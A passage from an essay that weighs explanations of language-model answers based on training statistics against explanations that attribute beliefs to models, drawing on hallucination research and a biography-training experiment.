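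Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. They point out that people also speak one word at a time. So even if a model's training explains a falsehood, "it only predicts the next word" may identify the wrong feature of that training.

The statistics explain why we should expect models to often be wrong about rarely mentioned facts, and why training may not stop them from guessing. They don't explain why a model guesses at one question and declines another. Explaining that requires a mechanism, such as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to familiar names.

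### Where the explanations compete

Like attributions of knowledge, these explanations don't require knowing a model's mechanism. McCoy and colleagues made their predictions from the training task, and Kalai and colleagues proved their bound for models of any architecture. To see which kind of explanation predicts more, we can use Lederman and Mahowald's three standards for explanations that appeal to beliefs. The predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out.

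One of their examples is a model that has been given the information that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. If we say the model believes this, we can easily predict that it will describe Lu as someone who reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. In principle we could get the same predictions from the training text and the weights, but nobody could do the calculation. The attribution is useful even when the model makes something up. If it says, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

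Kalai and colleagues' argument gives us reason to expect that a model will sometimes invent an employer for someone like Lu, but not that it will choose Harvard, or what it will say next. We can predict what it will say next by attributing a belief to the model, though that gives us no reason to expect the invention. So explanations from training are better for predicting which questions a model will get wrong, and attributions are better for predicting which of its answers will go together.

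Explanations from training also apply to every model trained in the same way, so they are more general but less able to explain why two such models differ. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both learned to predict text before their developer trained them further, but only Astra solved any of Bloom's problems. Saying that Astra knows more mathematics explains little of this difference, but it implies that Astra should also do better on other mathematical tests.

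In most cases the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. A nutcracker has a good spatial memory because its ancestors depended on buried seeds, and it digs in a particular spot because it remembers burying a seed there. Neither explanation replaces the other. Similarly, a model may output "Okayama" because it knows where the garden Koraku-en is, and it may know this because many people have written about the garden.

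These explanations compete when they predict different answers. In Yildirim and Paul's balancing test, for instance, only the explanation from the frequency of phrases would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse with the rarer words. The library view also competes with attributions of belief whenever its defenders add that models have no beliefs. That addition doesn't help explain why models are most accurate about common facts, so someone could accept the rest of the view and still say that a model believes Koraku-en is in Okayama.

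Experimenters can test how the two kinds of explanation fit together by changing what a model learns from. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on biographies of invented people, then trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but did badly on the questions, while models that had seen the same facts in several wordings answered most of them correctly. So how often and in how many ways people state a fact can help explain whether a model comes to know it or only to repeat a sentence about it.
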